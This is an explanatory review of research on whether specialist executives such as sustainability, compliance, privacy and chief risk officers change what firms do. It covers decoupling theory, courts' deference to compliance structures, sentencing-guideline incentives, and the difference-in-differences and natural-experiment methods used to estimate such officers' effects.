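# Do specialist executives such as sustainability, privacy and compliance chiefs change what firms do?

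## The officers, and how symbolic adoption differs from real change

A specialist officer is a senior executive responsible for one area of outside concern, such as pollution, privacy or legal compliance. Companies often create such a post when regulators, investors or the public press them about a problem, and AI companies now have similar executives for model safety. Researchers in management, sociology and law have spent several decades asking whether these officers change how firms behave. They call it symbolic adoption when a firm creates a post that signals concern but its conduct stays much the same. An appointment has a substantive effect when it leads the firm to do something it would not otherwise have done, or to avoid harm that would otherwise have occurred. Outsiders have trouble telling the two apart, because an officer with little effect can have the same title, number of staff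 and coverage in the annual report as an effective one.

Most of the research covers six kinds of officer. A chief sustainability officer manages the firm's effect on the environment, and often on workers and communities, and reports on it to investors. An ethics or compliance chief tries to keep employees within the law and the firm's code of conduct by writing rules, training people, running a hotline and investigating complaints. Chief risk officers work mainly in banks and insurers, where they estimate how much the firm could lose and argue for limits on what traders and lenders may do.

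A privacy officer oversees how the firm collects, uses and shares personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires some organizations to appoint one, called a data protection officer. A diversity officer works on the hiring, promotion and treatment of women and minorities. A chief information security officer, or CISO, defends the firm's computers and data against intruders and leads the response to break-ins.

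Most specialist officers do not run the operations that cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Plant managers run the plants, trading desks make the trades, and product teams decide what data an app collects. The officers mostly have to get other managers, who have their own targets, to act differently, so it is an open question whether the post changes what a firm does.

### Why a firm might want the post without the change

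The classic account of symbolic adoption is *Institutionalized Organizations*, an essay by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). The accepted theory held that organizations have departments, job titles and procedures because these coordinate work efficiently. But people who studied organizations up close kept finding that employees broke the rules, decisions were not carried out, and evaluations were too vague to control anything. Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why every organization has an organization chart if the chart describes the work poorly.

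Meyer and Rowan's answer was legitimacy. Laws, public opinion, professional training and the courts' ideas of negligence help define what a properly run organization contains. An organization with the expected parts looks prudent, so it gets loans, donations and trust more easily and may avoid lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Their examples include safety departments and No Smoking signs, which a company needs to escape a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them. They also noticed that, since nobody can say what a safety department adds to output, accountants assume that it is necessary and value it at what such services cost elsewhere.

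A structure built to satisfy outsiders gets in the way of the work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and cost money to follow, and different outsiders make conflicting demands. An organization that refuses the demands loses support. If it admits that its structure does not suit its work, it loses the legitimacy it wanted, and if it promises reform, it concedes that the present arrangements are wrong. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations commonly settle on decoupling, a gap between the formal structure and daily practice. Managers hand sensitive activities to professionals and stop supervising them closely. Goals become vague, inspection becomes a ritual, and people count what is easy to count, so hospitals report treatments rather than cures.

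This arrangement depends on good faith. Employees assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and overlook signs that they aren't. Boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies similarly accept credentials and broad assurances, because these are a steadier basis for dealing with an organization than constant checking.

A chief executive with a sustainability officer can answer a question about pollution by naming the person in charge of it, and the question may well stop there without anyone having lied. Meyer and Rowan insisted that the confidence people place in such structures is not fraudulent, and they took no position on whether loosely coupled organizations serve society worse overall. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) supports their point about motive. It draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations,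 and it found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without anyone intending it.

The 1977 essay argues from examples and does not test its claims, and many of its best examples are schools and hospitals. It places organizations on a range from producers whose output customers can judge to organizations that depend on people's confidence in them. A customer or a court can find a car defective, but it is harder to discredit a high school graduate. Manufacturers and banks can still have room for ceremony, because the customer who inspects the car does not inspect the paint shop's emissions, and specialist officers tend to work in the parts of a business that outsiders see least.

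Large companies do sometimes decouple, meaning that they adopt a policy without carrying it out. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed American corporations that announced programs to buy back their own shares in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders wanted proof that managers were under control. Some firms bought the shares, while others adopted the program but largely failed to carry it out. Decoupling is unusually easy to detect in buybacks because spending leaves a clear record, which an officer's influence on a plant manager does not.

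### Vague law, and judges who accept the structure

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, explained where many of these structures come from in a 1992 article on American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. According to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast page on Edelman's work, employers are in this position when a law's terms are ambiguous, it constrains procedures, and its enforcement is weak. They respond by creating offices and positions to deal with the law. If a response survives legal challenge, or never meets one, other employers copy it.

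The later and more troubling part of the theory concerns the courts. Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger's *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999) examines internal grievance procedures, which let employees complain of discrimination without going to court. Personnel professionals promoted these procedures, and employers adopted them partly to show compliance. Judges then adjusted their idea of fairness to include them. This gave the procedures legal value, so employers had a sound business reason to have them even if they prevented no discrimination. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that regulated organizations help to make the content of the law.

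Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the idea on 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999, taking every fiftieth case from a legal database. Trained law students read each opinion and noted how the judge treated 45 types of structure, including policies, procedures and officers. They recorded "deference" when a judge took a structure as a sign of nondiscrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not. In this sample, deference grew over the period and was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout and when the legal question depended on something nobody could observe directly.

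In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) studied how employees fared when judges deferred to an employer's compliance structures, accepting them without examining whether they were adequate. In the federal trial courts, such deference appeared in 20 to 30 percent of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from nothing before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. Each structure that a judge deferred to was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. The fall was only slightly larger when the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate.

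One of their cases, *Leopold v. Baccarat* (New York, 2000), shows how far this can go. An employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's anti-harassment policy directed employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in her case was the man she was accusing, and promised no protection against retaliation. The court acknowledged the flaw in the reporting procedure, dismissed her fear of retaliation, and ruled for the employer on the ground that "any reasonable policy will do."

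Krieger and colleagues admit that written opinions cannot show whether deference caused these defeats or whether judges had already made up their minds and used it as a convenient reason. They do have some evidence against the second explanation. The pattern persists when they compare opinions by the same judge, and it is stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise favor employees. It also holds in rulings on summary judgment, where the law forbids a judge to draw inferences in the employer's favor. The data cannot show how well the structures worked inside the firms, so Krieger and colleagues rely on earlier research for that. In that research, employers created compliance offices and appointed affirmative action managers but gave them no real authority to change how the organization behaved.

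### Policies that people carry out to no purpose

The gap discussed so far is between what a firm has adopted and what it does, which Bromley and Powell (2012) called policy–practice decoupling. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, they argued that a different gap, means–ends decoupling, has become more common and does more damage. Organizations now face steady pressure to be accountable and transparent, and to bring their practices into line with their policies. Many do so, but the practices may have little connection with the goal.

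Suppose a privacy officer requires a risk assessment for every new product. Under policy–practice decoupling, the product teams skip the assessment. Under means–ends decoupling, they complete every one honestly and on time, but the firm keeps collecting the same data. An auditor would catch only the first problem. Bromley and Powell expected that where the link between means and ends is hard to see, internal structures grow more complicated, the organization constantly reforms itself, and resources shift away from its main goals. A large compliance department is therefore weak evidence in either direction, because it may be preventing harm or may have grown because nobody can tell whether it does.

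### Why the post might matter after all

Two theories of management give reasons to expect more. The older is upper echelons theory, which holds that a firm reflects the people at the top of it. Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, proposed that the backgrounds of senior managers partly predict a firm's strategic choices and its performance. Executives face more information than they can absorb, so they interpret it in the light of their own experience. In his 2007 restatement, *Upper echelons theory*, Hambrick argued that executives' experiences, values and personalities affect how they read a situation, and therefore what they choose. If so, adding a former environmental engineer to the top management team, the small group who run the firm with the chief executive, should alter some decisions, because at least one member will see a leaking pipe as an environmental problem and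 not only a maintenance cost.

In William Ocasio's attention-based view, published in 1997, the position matters more than the person who holds it. Executives can consider only a few issues at a time, and which ones they consider depends on the firm's meetings, reports and budget rounds, and on who takes part in them. The firm acts on the problems and remedies that reach its decision-makers through these channels. A specialist officer with a regular place on the agenda brings one kind of problem to their attention, which could change what the firm does even if the officer has no unusual background or convictions.

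When one officer replaces another, the firm's conduct should shift with the successor's background if the person matters most. If the channel matters most, conduct should hold steady as long as the successor keeps the same access and place on the agenda. Both theories give reason to doubt that an officer who has the title but never meets the people who decide will change what the firm does.

Appointing a specialist executive can also draw other managers' attention away from a problem. Once a firm has someone in charge of pollution, the plant managers may conclude that pollution is no longer their responsibility. Psychologists describe a related tendency, moral licensing, in which people behave less carefully after a visible good act. An appointment could in principle make a firm's conduct worse.

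### A ladder of outcomes

An appointment can fall short in many ways, so it helps to ask how many of four successive results it has achieved: someone holds the title, the officer does the work, the firm's decisions change, and harm is reduced.

A hypothetical factory coats steel fittings with zinc and rinses them in water that ends up in a river. In the first stage, the company names a chief sustainability officer in January and issues a press release, but the rinse water is as dirty as it was in December. In the second stage, reached by summer, she has four staff, a written discharge policy, monthly sampling and a training course for the line workers. This work is real and costs money, but the same amount of zinc is reaching the river.

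In the autumn, the plant manager proposes to put off replacing a worn filter until next year's budget. The officer takes the matter to the chief executive, and the plant installs a new one at once. She has now reached the third rung, because someone with authority over the operation has done what he would not otherwise have done. Over the winter, the zinc in the discharge falls from five milligrams per liter to two and stays there, which puts her on the fourth rung.

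Even the last step, from a changed decision to a cleaner river, can fail. If the company had met its target by sending the dirtiest jobs to a contractor upstream, the river would have been no cleaner. If orders had slumped that winter, the zinc would have fallen without any help from her, which is one reason before-and-after figures for a single firm are weak evidence that an officer made a difference.

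The higher rungs are also harder for an outsider to see. Anyone can read the press release, and the sustainability report will describe the training course. The argument about the filter may be recorded only in a few internal emails. Measuring the zinc takes a meter, and for some harms, such as the misuse of personal data, no meter exists. A judge who takes a written policy as proof of fair treatment is in effect inferring the highest rung from the lowest.

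*Decoupling Among CSR Policies, Programs, and Impacts* used a rating agency's scores for about 1,000 large companies in 24 countries to compare corporate social responsibility (CSR) policies, the programs meant to carry them out, and the results for various environmental and social issues. On most issues, better policies went with better programs, and better programs went with better results, which suggests that the policies were not purely ceremonial. Even a weak policy or program did more than none. Programs were also stronger where the board itself was responsible for the subject. However, the scores are the agency's judgments, and the agency may rate results more favorably after reading a good policy. A company that already cares about pollution is also likely to write a policy, run a program and pollute less, regardless of what the policy adds.

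## Why firms create and abolish these posts

A company's reason for appointing an officer affects what the officer can do. A company that hires a compliance chief to satisfy prosecutors will probably pay for the things prosecutors check, such as written rules and training records. A company that has just paid a large fine has more reason to let the officer interfere with sales. Press releases are a poor guide to motive, so researchers look at when firms make these appointments and what else was happening at the time.

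### Competitors, good and bad

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Catch Up with the Good and Stay Away from the Bad* that chief executives appoint sustainability officers in response to how other companies in their industry behave. Firms compete for the approval of investors, customers, regulators and other stakeholders, and chief executives pay attention to sustainability when that competition shifts. When competitors improve their conduct, the firm looks worse by comparison. When competitors behave badly, the chief executive expects the public to demand more of the whole industry and to punish later lapses more harshly. In both cases, appointing a sustainability officer seems more important and urgent.

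The effect of competitors' conduct should depend on the chief executive's outlook. Wang and colleagues argued that prevention-focused chief executives, who care mainly about avoiding losses, are more likely to appoint an officer as competitors' good conduct increases, and less likely as their bad conduct increases. They argued the reverse for chief executives who think mostly about the future. This makes sense if a competitor's improvement threatens the firm's standing now, while a competitor's scandal leads to harsher treatment only later and may even make the firm look good in the meantime.

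Wang and colleagues used a conjoint experiment, in which executives make decisions about invented scenarios that differ in several features at once. Suppose two scenarios are identical except that competitors have cut their emissions in one of them. If executives are more willing to appoint an officer in that scenario, the competitors' conduct must be the reason. In real industries, competitors' conduct tends to change along with regulation and customer demand, so its effect is hard to isolate. However, executives may choose differently at a real firm, where an appointment costs money and a finance director may object.

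On this account, a chief executive can want a sustainability officer without having a particular environmental problem to fix. An appointment that outsiders notice may be enough to keep up with competitors, although a chief executive who fears harsher penalties also has a reason to want fewer spills. If the account is right, the officer's effect is also harder to measure, because companies that make appointments while their whole industry is improving might have improved anyway.

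### A discount on criminal fines

Firms appoint compliance chiefs partly to reduce the fines they could face if their employees commit crimes. Under American federal law, a company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit on its behalf. The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines, which took effect in November 1991, set out how federal judges should punish such companies, including a formula that lowered fines for those that had tried to prevent the crime.

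The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *1994 Guideline Manual* (1994) sets out how judges calculate a convicted company's fine. The judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table based on the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then multiplies the base according to a culpability score, which starts at five points, for a fine of one to two times the base. An effective program to prevent and detect crime subtracts three points, which lowers the fine to 0.4 to 0.8 times the base. For a base fine of $10 million, the program lowers the range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. If the company also reports the crime promptly, before an investigation is imminent, and then cooperates fully and accepts responsibility, its score falls by another five points and the range drops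 to $0.5–2 million.

To earn the discount, a program had to include at least seven steps, among them training, monitoring, consistent discipline, and a way for employees to report crimes without fear of retaliation. Companies wanted a senior compliance officer because another step required them to give overall responsibility for compliance to specific people among their "high-level personnel," a term that covers directors, executive officers and the heads of major units.

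A company could get the discount even if its program had failed to stop the crime. But it lost the discount if a senior manager, or anyone responsible for the program, had taken part in the crime, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. It also lost the discount if it unreasonably delayed telling the authorities.

Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations over thirty years, and only 11 received this discount for an effective program, according to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, a review for the Sentencing Commission by Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022). About 90 percent had no program at all. Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of a program may contribute to prosecutions. It may, but 70 percent of these organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and businesses of that size seldom have a compliance department whether or not they break the law. Prosecutors may also have spared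 companies with good programs, which would then be missing from the count. The formula also does not cover environmental crimes, which made up 24 percent of the cases.

The guidelines mattered more outside sentencing. In 1996 a Delaware court considered whether Caremark's directors could be personally liable for failing to supervise the company. The court held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has adequate systems for informing them, and it said that any rational director would take the guidelines into account. In 1999 Eric Holder, the deputy attorney general, announced that prosecutors would weigh a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it, and most companies gain far more from avoiding a charge than from a smaller fine after conviction.

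Congress added to the pressure with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which directed the Commission to make sure the guidelines were strong enough to deter and punish corporate crime. The Commission's 2004 amendments spelled out the board's duty to oversee the program, extended training to senior managers, and required companies to promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct. In 2010 the Commission encouraged companies to give the people who run the program access to the board.

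Grilli and colleagues report that the number of companies with compliance and ethics departments rose sharply right after 1991, and credit the guidelines with helping to create the job of ethics and compliance officer. They were assessing their own agency's work, and they had no comparison group of similar companies that the guidelines did not reach. Still, the guidelines asked for a named senior person and companies soon began to appoint one, so the two are probably related.

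Justice Department guidance, first issued in 2017, tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's compliance program is well designed, applied in good faith, and effective in practice. Appointing a compliance chief is therefore not supposed to be enough to satisfy them.

### Everyone's scandal and one's own

Companies under the same laws did not all appoint an ethics and compliance officer at the same time, or give the officer the same resources. Chandler (2014), in *Organizational Susceptibility to Institutional Complexity*, studied how firms adopted the post between 1990 and 2008, a period that includes both the original guidelines and Sarbanes-Oxley. Public attention to business ethics rose around particular events and then faded. Some of these events affected many firms at once, and others affected a single firm.

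Chandler found that broad events determined when firms created the post, while events at the firm determined how much they spent on it. A new federal law might lead a hundred companies to appoint an ethics officer in the same year, but the ones that had recently been in trouble would give the officer a real staff and budget. (Data breaches are a similar trigger for security chiefs.) The budget is therefore a better guide to how serious a company is than the date of the appointment, because many other companies were probably making the same appointment at the time.

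Counting reported misconduct can be a misleading way to judge whether better-funded officers did more good. *Why Institutions Matter* (Chandler, 2015) found few reported ethics transgressions at firms that committed few resources to the post and at firms that committed a lot, and the most at firms in between. Chandler's explanation is that people had given up on the first group and did not bother to complain, while the firms that spent the most really did behave well. A moderate commitment raised expectations and encouraged people to come forward before conduct had improved enough to satisfy them.

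The same pattern could also arise if trouble at a firm leads it to spend more on the post, as Chandler's earlier study found. Some of the firms in the middle may then have had more misconduct to begin with. On either explanation, neither a rise in complaints after an appointment nor an absence of complaints shows how well the officer is doing.

### The spread of sustainability officers

Sustainability officers have become much more common, even though no American sentencing rule reduces a company's penalty for having one. Black, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Compensation Incentives and the Effect of Chief Sustainability Officers*, trace the post's rise to DuPont's appointment of Linda Fisher in 2004. They searched executives' job titles at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American firms, and found that the share with a sustainability officer rose from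 10.96 percent in 2007 to 38.69 percent in 2022.

Black and colleagues define the post broadly. They count, for example, a senior vice president of environmental, health, safety and social responsibility, as long as the executive's duties include sustainability. Some of these jobs probably existed under other names long before companies began to talk about sustainability. INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Make the Most of a Chief Sustainability Officer* reports that 25 S&P 500 companies had such an officer in 2004, the year Fisher was appointed, and 90 had one in 2014. The counts differ on where the post began, but they show that it grew quickly.

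In 2022 only 2.88 percent of S&P 1500 companies had one of these officers among their five highest-paid executives, or about one in thirteen of the companies that had one at all.

### The first decline

Weinreb Group, a search firm that recruits sustainability officers, has been counting them since 2011. It includes only people whose title contains the exact words "chief sustainability officer," so its totals are much smaller than those of broader counts. Weinreb Group's *The 2026 Chief Sustainability Officer Report* (2026) found 193 such officers at publicly traded companies in July 2026, down from 216 in January 2025, the first fall since the counts began. Officers left their jobs at about the usual rate, but the share who were newly appointed dropped from the usual 62 percent or so to 24 percent. Companies were apparently leaving vacancies unfilled and creating fewer new posts.

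Among the officers who remained, the share reporting to the chief executive also fell, from 33 percent to 14 percent, while a growing share reported to the legal department. If an officer's influence depends on access to decision-makers, as the attention-based view holds, this loss of access matters more than the missing titles.

Weinreb Group reads the change as a sign of maturity. A chief executive takes a close interest while the company is setting up a sustainability function, and once it is running, the function moves to wherever it is most useful. The survey gives this some support. Eighty percent of officers said that their budgets had grown or stayed level since January 2025, and 88 percent said the same of the board's engagement. In addition, 42 percent reported more people working on sustainability outside their own teams, which is what one would expect if ordinary departments were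 taking over the work. (The report's introduction turns this into a 42 percent increase in the number of such people, which is a different and much stronger claim.)

These answers come from 69 officers, 36 percent of those on the list. All of them still had the job, so the survey could not show what happened to budgets at companies that had abolished the post. Weinreb Group also makes money by filling these posts, which gives it a commercial interest in concluding that sustainability is secure. The reporting figures may be unreliable too. If they come from the survey, 14 percent is about ten people, and different officers may have answered in 2025.

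Even the fall in the total is a little uncertain. Weinreb Group's *Staying the Course in an Era of Increased Regulation and Political Volatility* (2025) put the earlier number at 215, and it used different rules for which companies counted as American. An officer whose employer changed the title to "head of sustainability" would also drop off the list while doing the same job.

The rival explanation is that outside pressure fell. By early 2025 sustainability had become a political target in the United States, facing hostile legislation and social media campaigns as part of the same backlash that led some companies to remove diversity posts. Nearly a quarter of the officers in the 2025 survey said they were softening their public statements. In 2026 one officer wrote that regulatory pressure was easing, though customer pressure was still increasing. Weinreb Group itself says that the post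 grew at "a particular cultural and political moment" and that the decline may be a correction as less committed companies change course. It also cautions that a single fall does not establish a trend.

Pressure had not disappeared, since 57 percent of the officers still named regulatory requirements among their main challenges. But if companies create these posts when outsiders are watching, as both Wang and Chandler argue, weaker pressure should first reduce new appointments, and most of the change was in new appointments. Maturity better explains the steady budgets at companies that kept their officers. Both explanations could be true, but of different companies. Testing this would require following the companies that dropped the post to see whether they kept their sustainability staff, spending and targets.

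## How to tell whether an appointment caused a change

A sustainability officer has cut a firm's emissions if they are lower than they would have been in the same year without her. If the company emitted 80,000 tons this year and would have emitted 85,000 without her, she prevented 5,000. Nobody can observe the second figure, and knowing which companies created or dropped the post does not reveal it. Researchers have to estimate it from the firm's own past, from other firms, or from both, and much of the disagreement about specialist officers is over how good these estimates are.

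### Why simple comparisons mislead

Firms that appoint an officer already differ from firms that do not, a problem known as selection. Robert Hoyt and André Liebenberg studied 26 American companies that had announced the appointment of a chief risk officer, and the trade magazine Risk.net reported the result under the headline *CROs mean more debt, says study*. The article suggested that a new risk officer might be a sign of weakness. Someone who found these companies in trouble a few years later could easily blame the officers for debts they were hired to manage. An officer can also get credit for changes she didn't cause, if a board that worries about pollution both appoints her and buys better filters.

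Timing is a related problem. Firms often act after a bad year, as Chandler found with spending on ethics officers. But a bad year is usually partly bad luck, so the next year tends to be better whatever the firm does. A chemical company that normally has one spill a year might have three, appoint an officer, and go back to one. Economists call this Ashenfelter's dip, after a labor economist who studied job training. Zhang (2026), in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*, explains that workers' earnings often fall shortly before they enter a training program. The fall is temporary, so earnings would have recovered anyway, but the program gets credit for the recovery.

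A company in trouble also tends to make several changes at once. In the month that it names a compliance chief, it may also replace the chief executive, settle with prosecutors and close its worst plant. Studying that company alone can't show how much each change contributed to the results. Data from other companies help only if some of them made the same other changes without appointing a compliance chief.

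Sometimes the measure of success is flawed. Many studies rely on ratings of a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. If an agency gives five points for having a sustainability officer, a company's score rises by five when it appoints one, and a careful study will find a five-point effect even if nothing else changes. Ratings can also reward companies for what they say. According to the asset manager Mirova, ESG scores from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) had a correlation of 57 percent with what companies claimed about their environmental efforts and of minus 26 percent with what they did. LSEG has since replaced its scoring method, as A-Team Insight's *LSEG Rebuilds ESG Scoring From Scratch* describes, but many existing studies use older scores. A better comparison group does not fix this problem, so the researcher needs a different measure, such as tons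 of pollution. When results on sustainability officers conflict, this is one reason to look closely at what each study measured.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time at firms that made an appointment with the change at firms that did not:

estimate = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose emissions fall from 100 to 80 at firms that appoint officers and from 100 to 85 at other firms. The estimated effect is (80 − 100) − (85 − 100) = −20 + 15 = −5. If we looked only at the firms with officers, we would attribute the whole fall of 20 to the appointments, even though emissions also fell by 15 at firms without officers, perhaps because fuel prices rose or a new regulation took effect.

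The calculation is right only if adopters' emissions would also have fallen by 15 without the officers. This assumption, called parallel trends, allows the two groups to start from different levels but requires that the gap between them would have stayed the same without the appointments.

A decline that began before the appointments breaks the assumption. Suppose the researcher finds figures for one earlier period:

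| Period | Adopters | Others | Adopters minus others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 105 | 100 | +5 |
| Just before the appointments | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| After the appointments | 80 | 85 | −5 |

Adopters had already gained five points on the other firms before they had any officers. If they had kept gaining at the same rate, the gap would have reached −5 anyway, so the officers had no effect. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) formalizes this reasoning by projecting the earlier trend forward instead of assuming that the gap would have stayed constant. But it is also an assumption that the trend would have continued. Firms may improve more slowly once they have fixed the leaks that were cheapest to fix, in which case the officers did have some effect.

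A temporary bad year can produce the same false result. Suppose adopters normally emit 95, but broken equipment raised their emissions to 100 just before they appointed their officers. Repairing the equipment brings emissions back to 95, and the general decline of 15 brings them to 80. The estimate is again −5, even if the officers had nothing to do with the repairs.

Whether parallel trends is believable therefore depends on why some firms made appointments and others did not. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) works out what the assumption requires for each kind of reason. If firms decide based on permanent traits, such as their industry, those traits must not also affect how fast emissions change. If researchers will not rule out any reason, the assumption is safe only when every firm's emissions would have changed by the same amount without an appointment.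 *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) concludes that parallel trends is likely to fail when decisions depend on past outcomes, as when a firm appoints someone after a scandal.

The error in a difference-in-differences estimate can be large. Ghanem and colleagues applied the method to an American job training program for which they also had experimental results. Their estimate was far from the experimental one, and adjusting for differences between participants and nonparticipants brought it closer.

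Many studies plot several earlier years to show that outcomes followed similar trends at firms that later appointed an executive and firms that did not. This is useful, but the studies also assume that those trends would have stayed similar without the appointments, which nobody can observe. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that this assumption cannot be tested when all the appointing firms act at the same time. When they act at different times, researchers can test some versions of it in part.

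### What other methods can remove

Firm fixed effects give each firm its own baseline, so the analysis compares a firm only with itself at other times. This removes the influence of anything permanent, such as a plant's location in a state with strict rules. It doesn't separate the effect of an appointment from the effects of other changes made at the same time, as when a new chief executive appoints a sustainability officer and replaces the boilers in the same year.

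Matching pairs each adopter with a similar firm that made no appointment. This accounts for differences that researchers can measure, such as size and industry, but not for how much the board cares about pollution. Matching firms on their past results reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others, according to *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*. Suppose an adopter normally emits 100, and its match is a cleaner firm that emitted 100 in one unusually bad year. The match soon returns to its usual 90, which makes the adopter's officer look like a failure by comparison.

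Researchers often combine matching with difference-in-differences, which also removes permanent differences that they could not measure. *The effects of patient education programs on medication use* uses this combination to study people with asthma and chronic lung disease, and notes that it cannot correct for a change in a patient's health after the matching. The same problem arises when a company changes owners after the matching.

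An instrumental variable is something that makes a firm more likely to appoint an officer but affects its conduct only through the appointment. Good ones are rare. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied the strength of risk management at banks, using the average change in that strength at similar banks as an instrument. Banks do copy one another, but an alarming event could lead them all to strengthen risk management and, separately, to take fewer risks. Competitors' conduct would be a poor instrument for sustainability officers for the same reason. If it prompts a chief executive to appoint an officer, as Wang and colleagues argue, it may also prompt him to cut emissions directly.

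Firms usually make these appointments in different years, which researchers call staggered adoption. The standard regression then compares late adopters partly with early adopters, whose officers are already at work. Suppose every officer cuts emissions by 2 units in her first year and by a further 8 in her second. If one firm appoints its officer a year after another, the late adopter cuts 2 units in the same year that the early adopter cuts 8. The difference is −2 − (−8), or +6, which makes it look as if the new officer increased emissions. Newer methods avoid this by comparing adopters only with firms that have not yet appointed anyone.

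Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-estimate 1,430 results from 116 economics papers and see how often the choice of method matters. The newer methods reversed the direction of the effect in 12.0 to 14.9 percent of comparisons. Many of these reversals involved imprecise estimates, and Hull put the chance of a statistically significant result in the wrong direction at only 0.7 to 2.4 percent. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, ran the same test on papers in two business journals and found reversals in 18.0 to 25.1 percent of comparisons. One possible reason for the higher rate is that early and late adopters differ more in business. That seems likely for specialist officers, since a company that created the post in 2004 probably had different reasons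 from one that did so in 2021. Most results keep their direction under the newer methods, but an older study of staggered appointments is more convincing if someone has re-estimated its results with them.

### A law that forced banks to act

A legal requirement avoids part of the selection problem, because some firms make the appointment whether they want it or not. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 after the banking crisis, required publicly traded American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Federal Reserve rules under the act also required banks with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and the committee. Banks had until 2015 to comply.

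In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used these requirements as a natural experiment. They followed 94 publicly traded banks from 2005 to 2015 and searched company filings by hand for risk committees and executives with "risk" in their titles.

The researchers counted a bank as treated only if it was large enough for the law to apply and did not yet have the required committee or officer when the law passed. Of 52 banks above $10 billion in both 2010 and 2014, 14 had no risk committee in 2010, and the other 38 served as the comparison group. Of 23 banks above $50 billion, only four had no risk officer, and the other 19 were the comparison group. They also dropped the years that a treated bank took to comply. If a bank formed its committee in 2012, they left out 2011 and counted the results from 2013 on.

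Using banks that already complied as the comparison group removes the effects of Dodd-Frank's other reforms if those reforms affected both groups equally. They included stress tests and the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account. The effects may have differed, because banks that already had risk committees tended to be larger and more complex, and the Volcker rule matters most to banks that trade a lot. If so, risk would have fallen further in the comparison group for reasons unrelated to committees, which could hide a benefit at the treated banks.

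The researchers used two main measures of risk, both based on share prices. Aggregate risk is the standard deviation of a bank's daily stock returns over a year, with a median of 1.7 percent. Tail risk is the average loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days, with a median of 3.6 percent. Because investors set share prices, both measures reflect investors' views of a bank as well as what its traders and lenders did.

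Average aggregate risk fell from 2.6 to 1.7 percent at the banks that had to create a committee, and from 2.9 to 1.6 percent at the banks that already had one. The difference-in-differences is −0.9 − (−1.3), or +0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The table gives estimates adjusted for the banks' size, profits, loans and other characteristics. A plus sign means risk rose at treated banks relative to the others.

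| Requirement | Aggregate risk | Tail risk | Aggregate risk, leaving out 2008–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any risk committee | +0.1 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Committee that met the legal requirements researchers could check | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Chief risk officer | +0.4 (significant) | +1.0 (significant) | −0.1 |

*Effects in percentage points, from Balasubramanyan and colleagues.*

The committees had no detectable effect on either measure. The risk officers appeared to raise aggregate risk by 0.4 points, or 23 percent of the median, but the effect disappeared when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. The recovery problem, this time in the comparison group, is probably the reason. Risk rose more during the crisis at banks that already had a risk officer, so it had further to fall afterward, which made the treated banks' smaller fall look like an increase. Risk officers also had no significant effect on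 the bank's trading in derivatives or its estimated chance of default. Their professional goals give separate reasons to think they might raise risk, but a result based on four banks and a financial crisis is weak evidence that they do.

One result favored the committees. Where a bank had to create a committee that met the checkable requirements, its estimated chance of defaulting within a year fell by 0.22 percentage points relative to the comparison banks, a large fall given that the median chance was 0.41 percent. Balasubramanyan and colleagues write in their conclusion that the effect disappears when they leave out 2008 and 2009, but their estimates without those years still include falls of 0.21 and 0.24 points, both more than twice their standard errors. This is one measure out of several, so the result may be due to chance, but it makes the overall finding slightly less consistent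 than the conclusion suggests.

The second design was a regression discontinuity, which compares banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. A bank with $10.1 billion in assets should be much like one with $9.9 billion, except that the law requires the larger bank to have a committee. The researchers included banks from $3 billion to $17 billion. They chose the lower limit because the Federal Reserve's next tier of banks starts there, and set the upper limit equally far above the threshold. This is a wide range, since a bank at the top is more than five times the size of one at the bottom. They found no significant difference in risk. They could not use this design for risk officers because only three suitable banks were anywhere near $50 billion.

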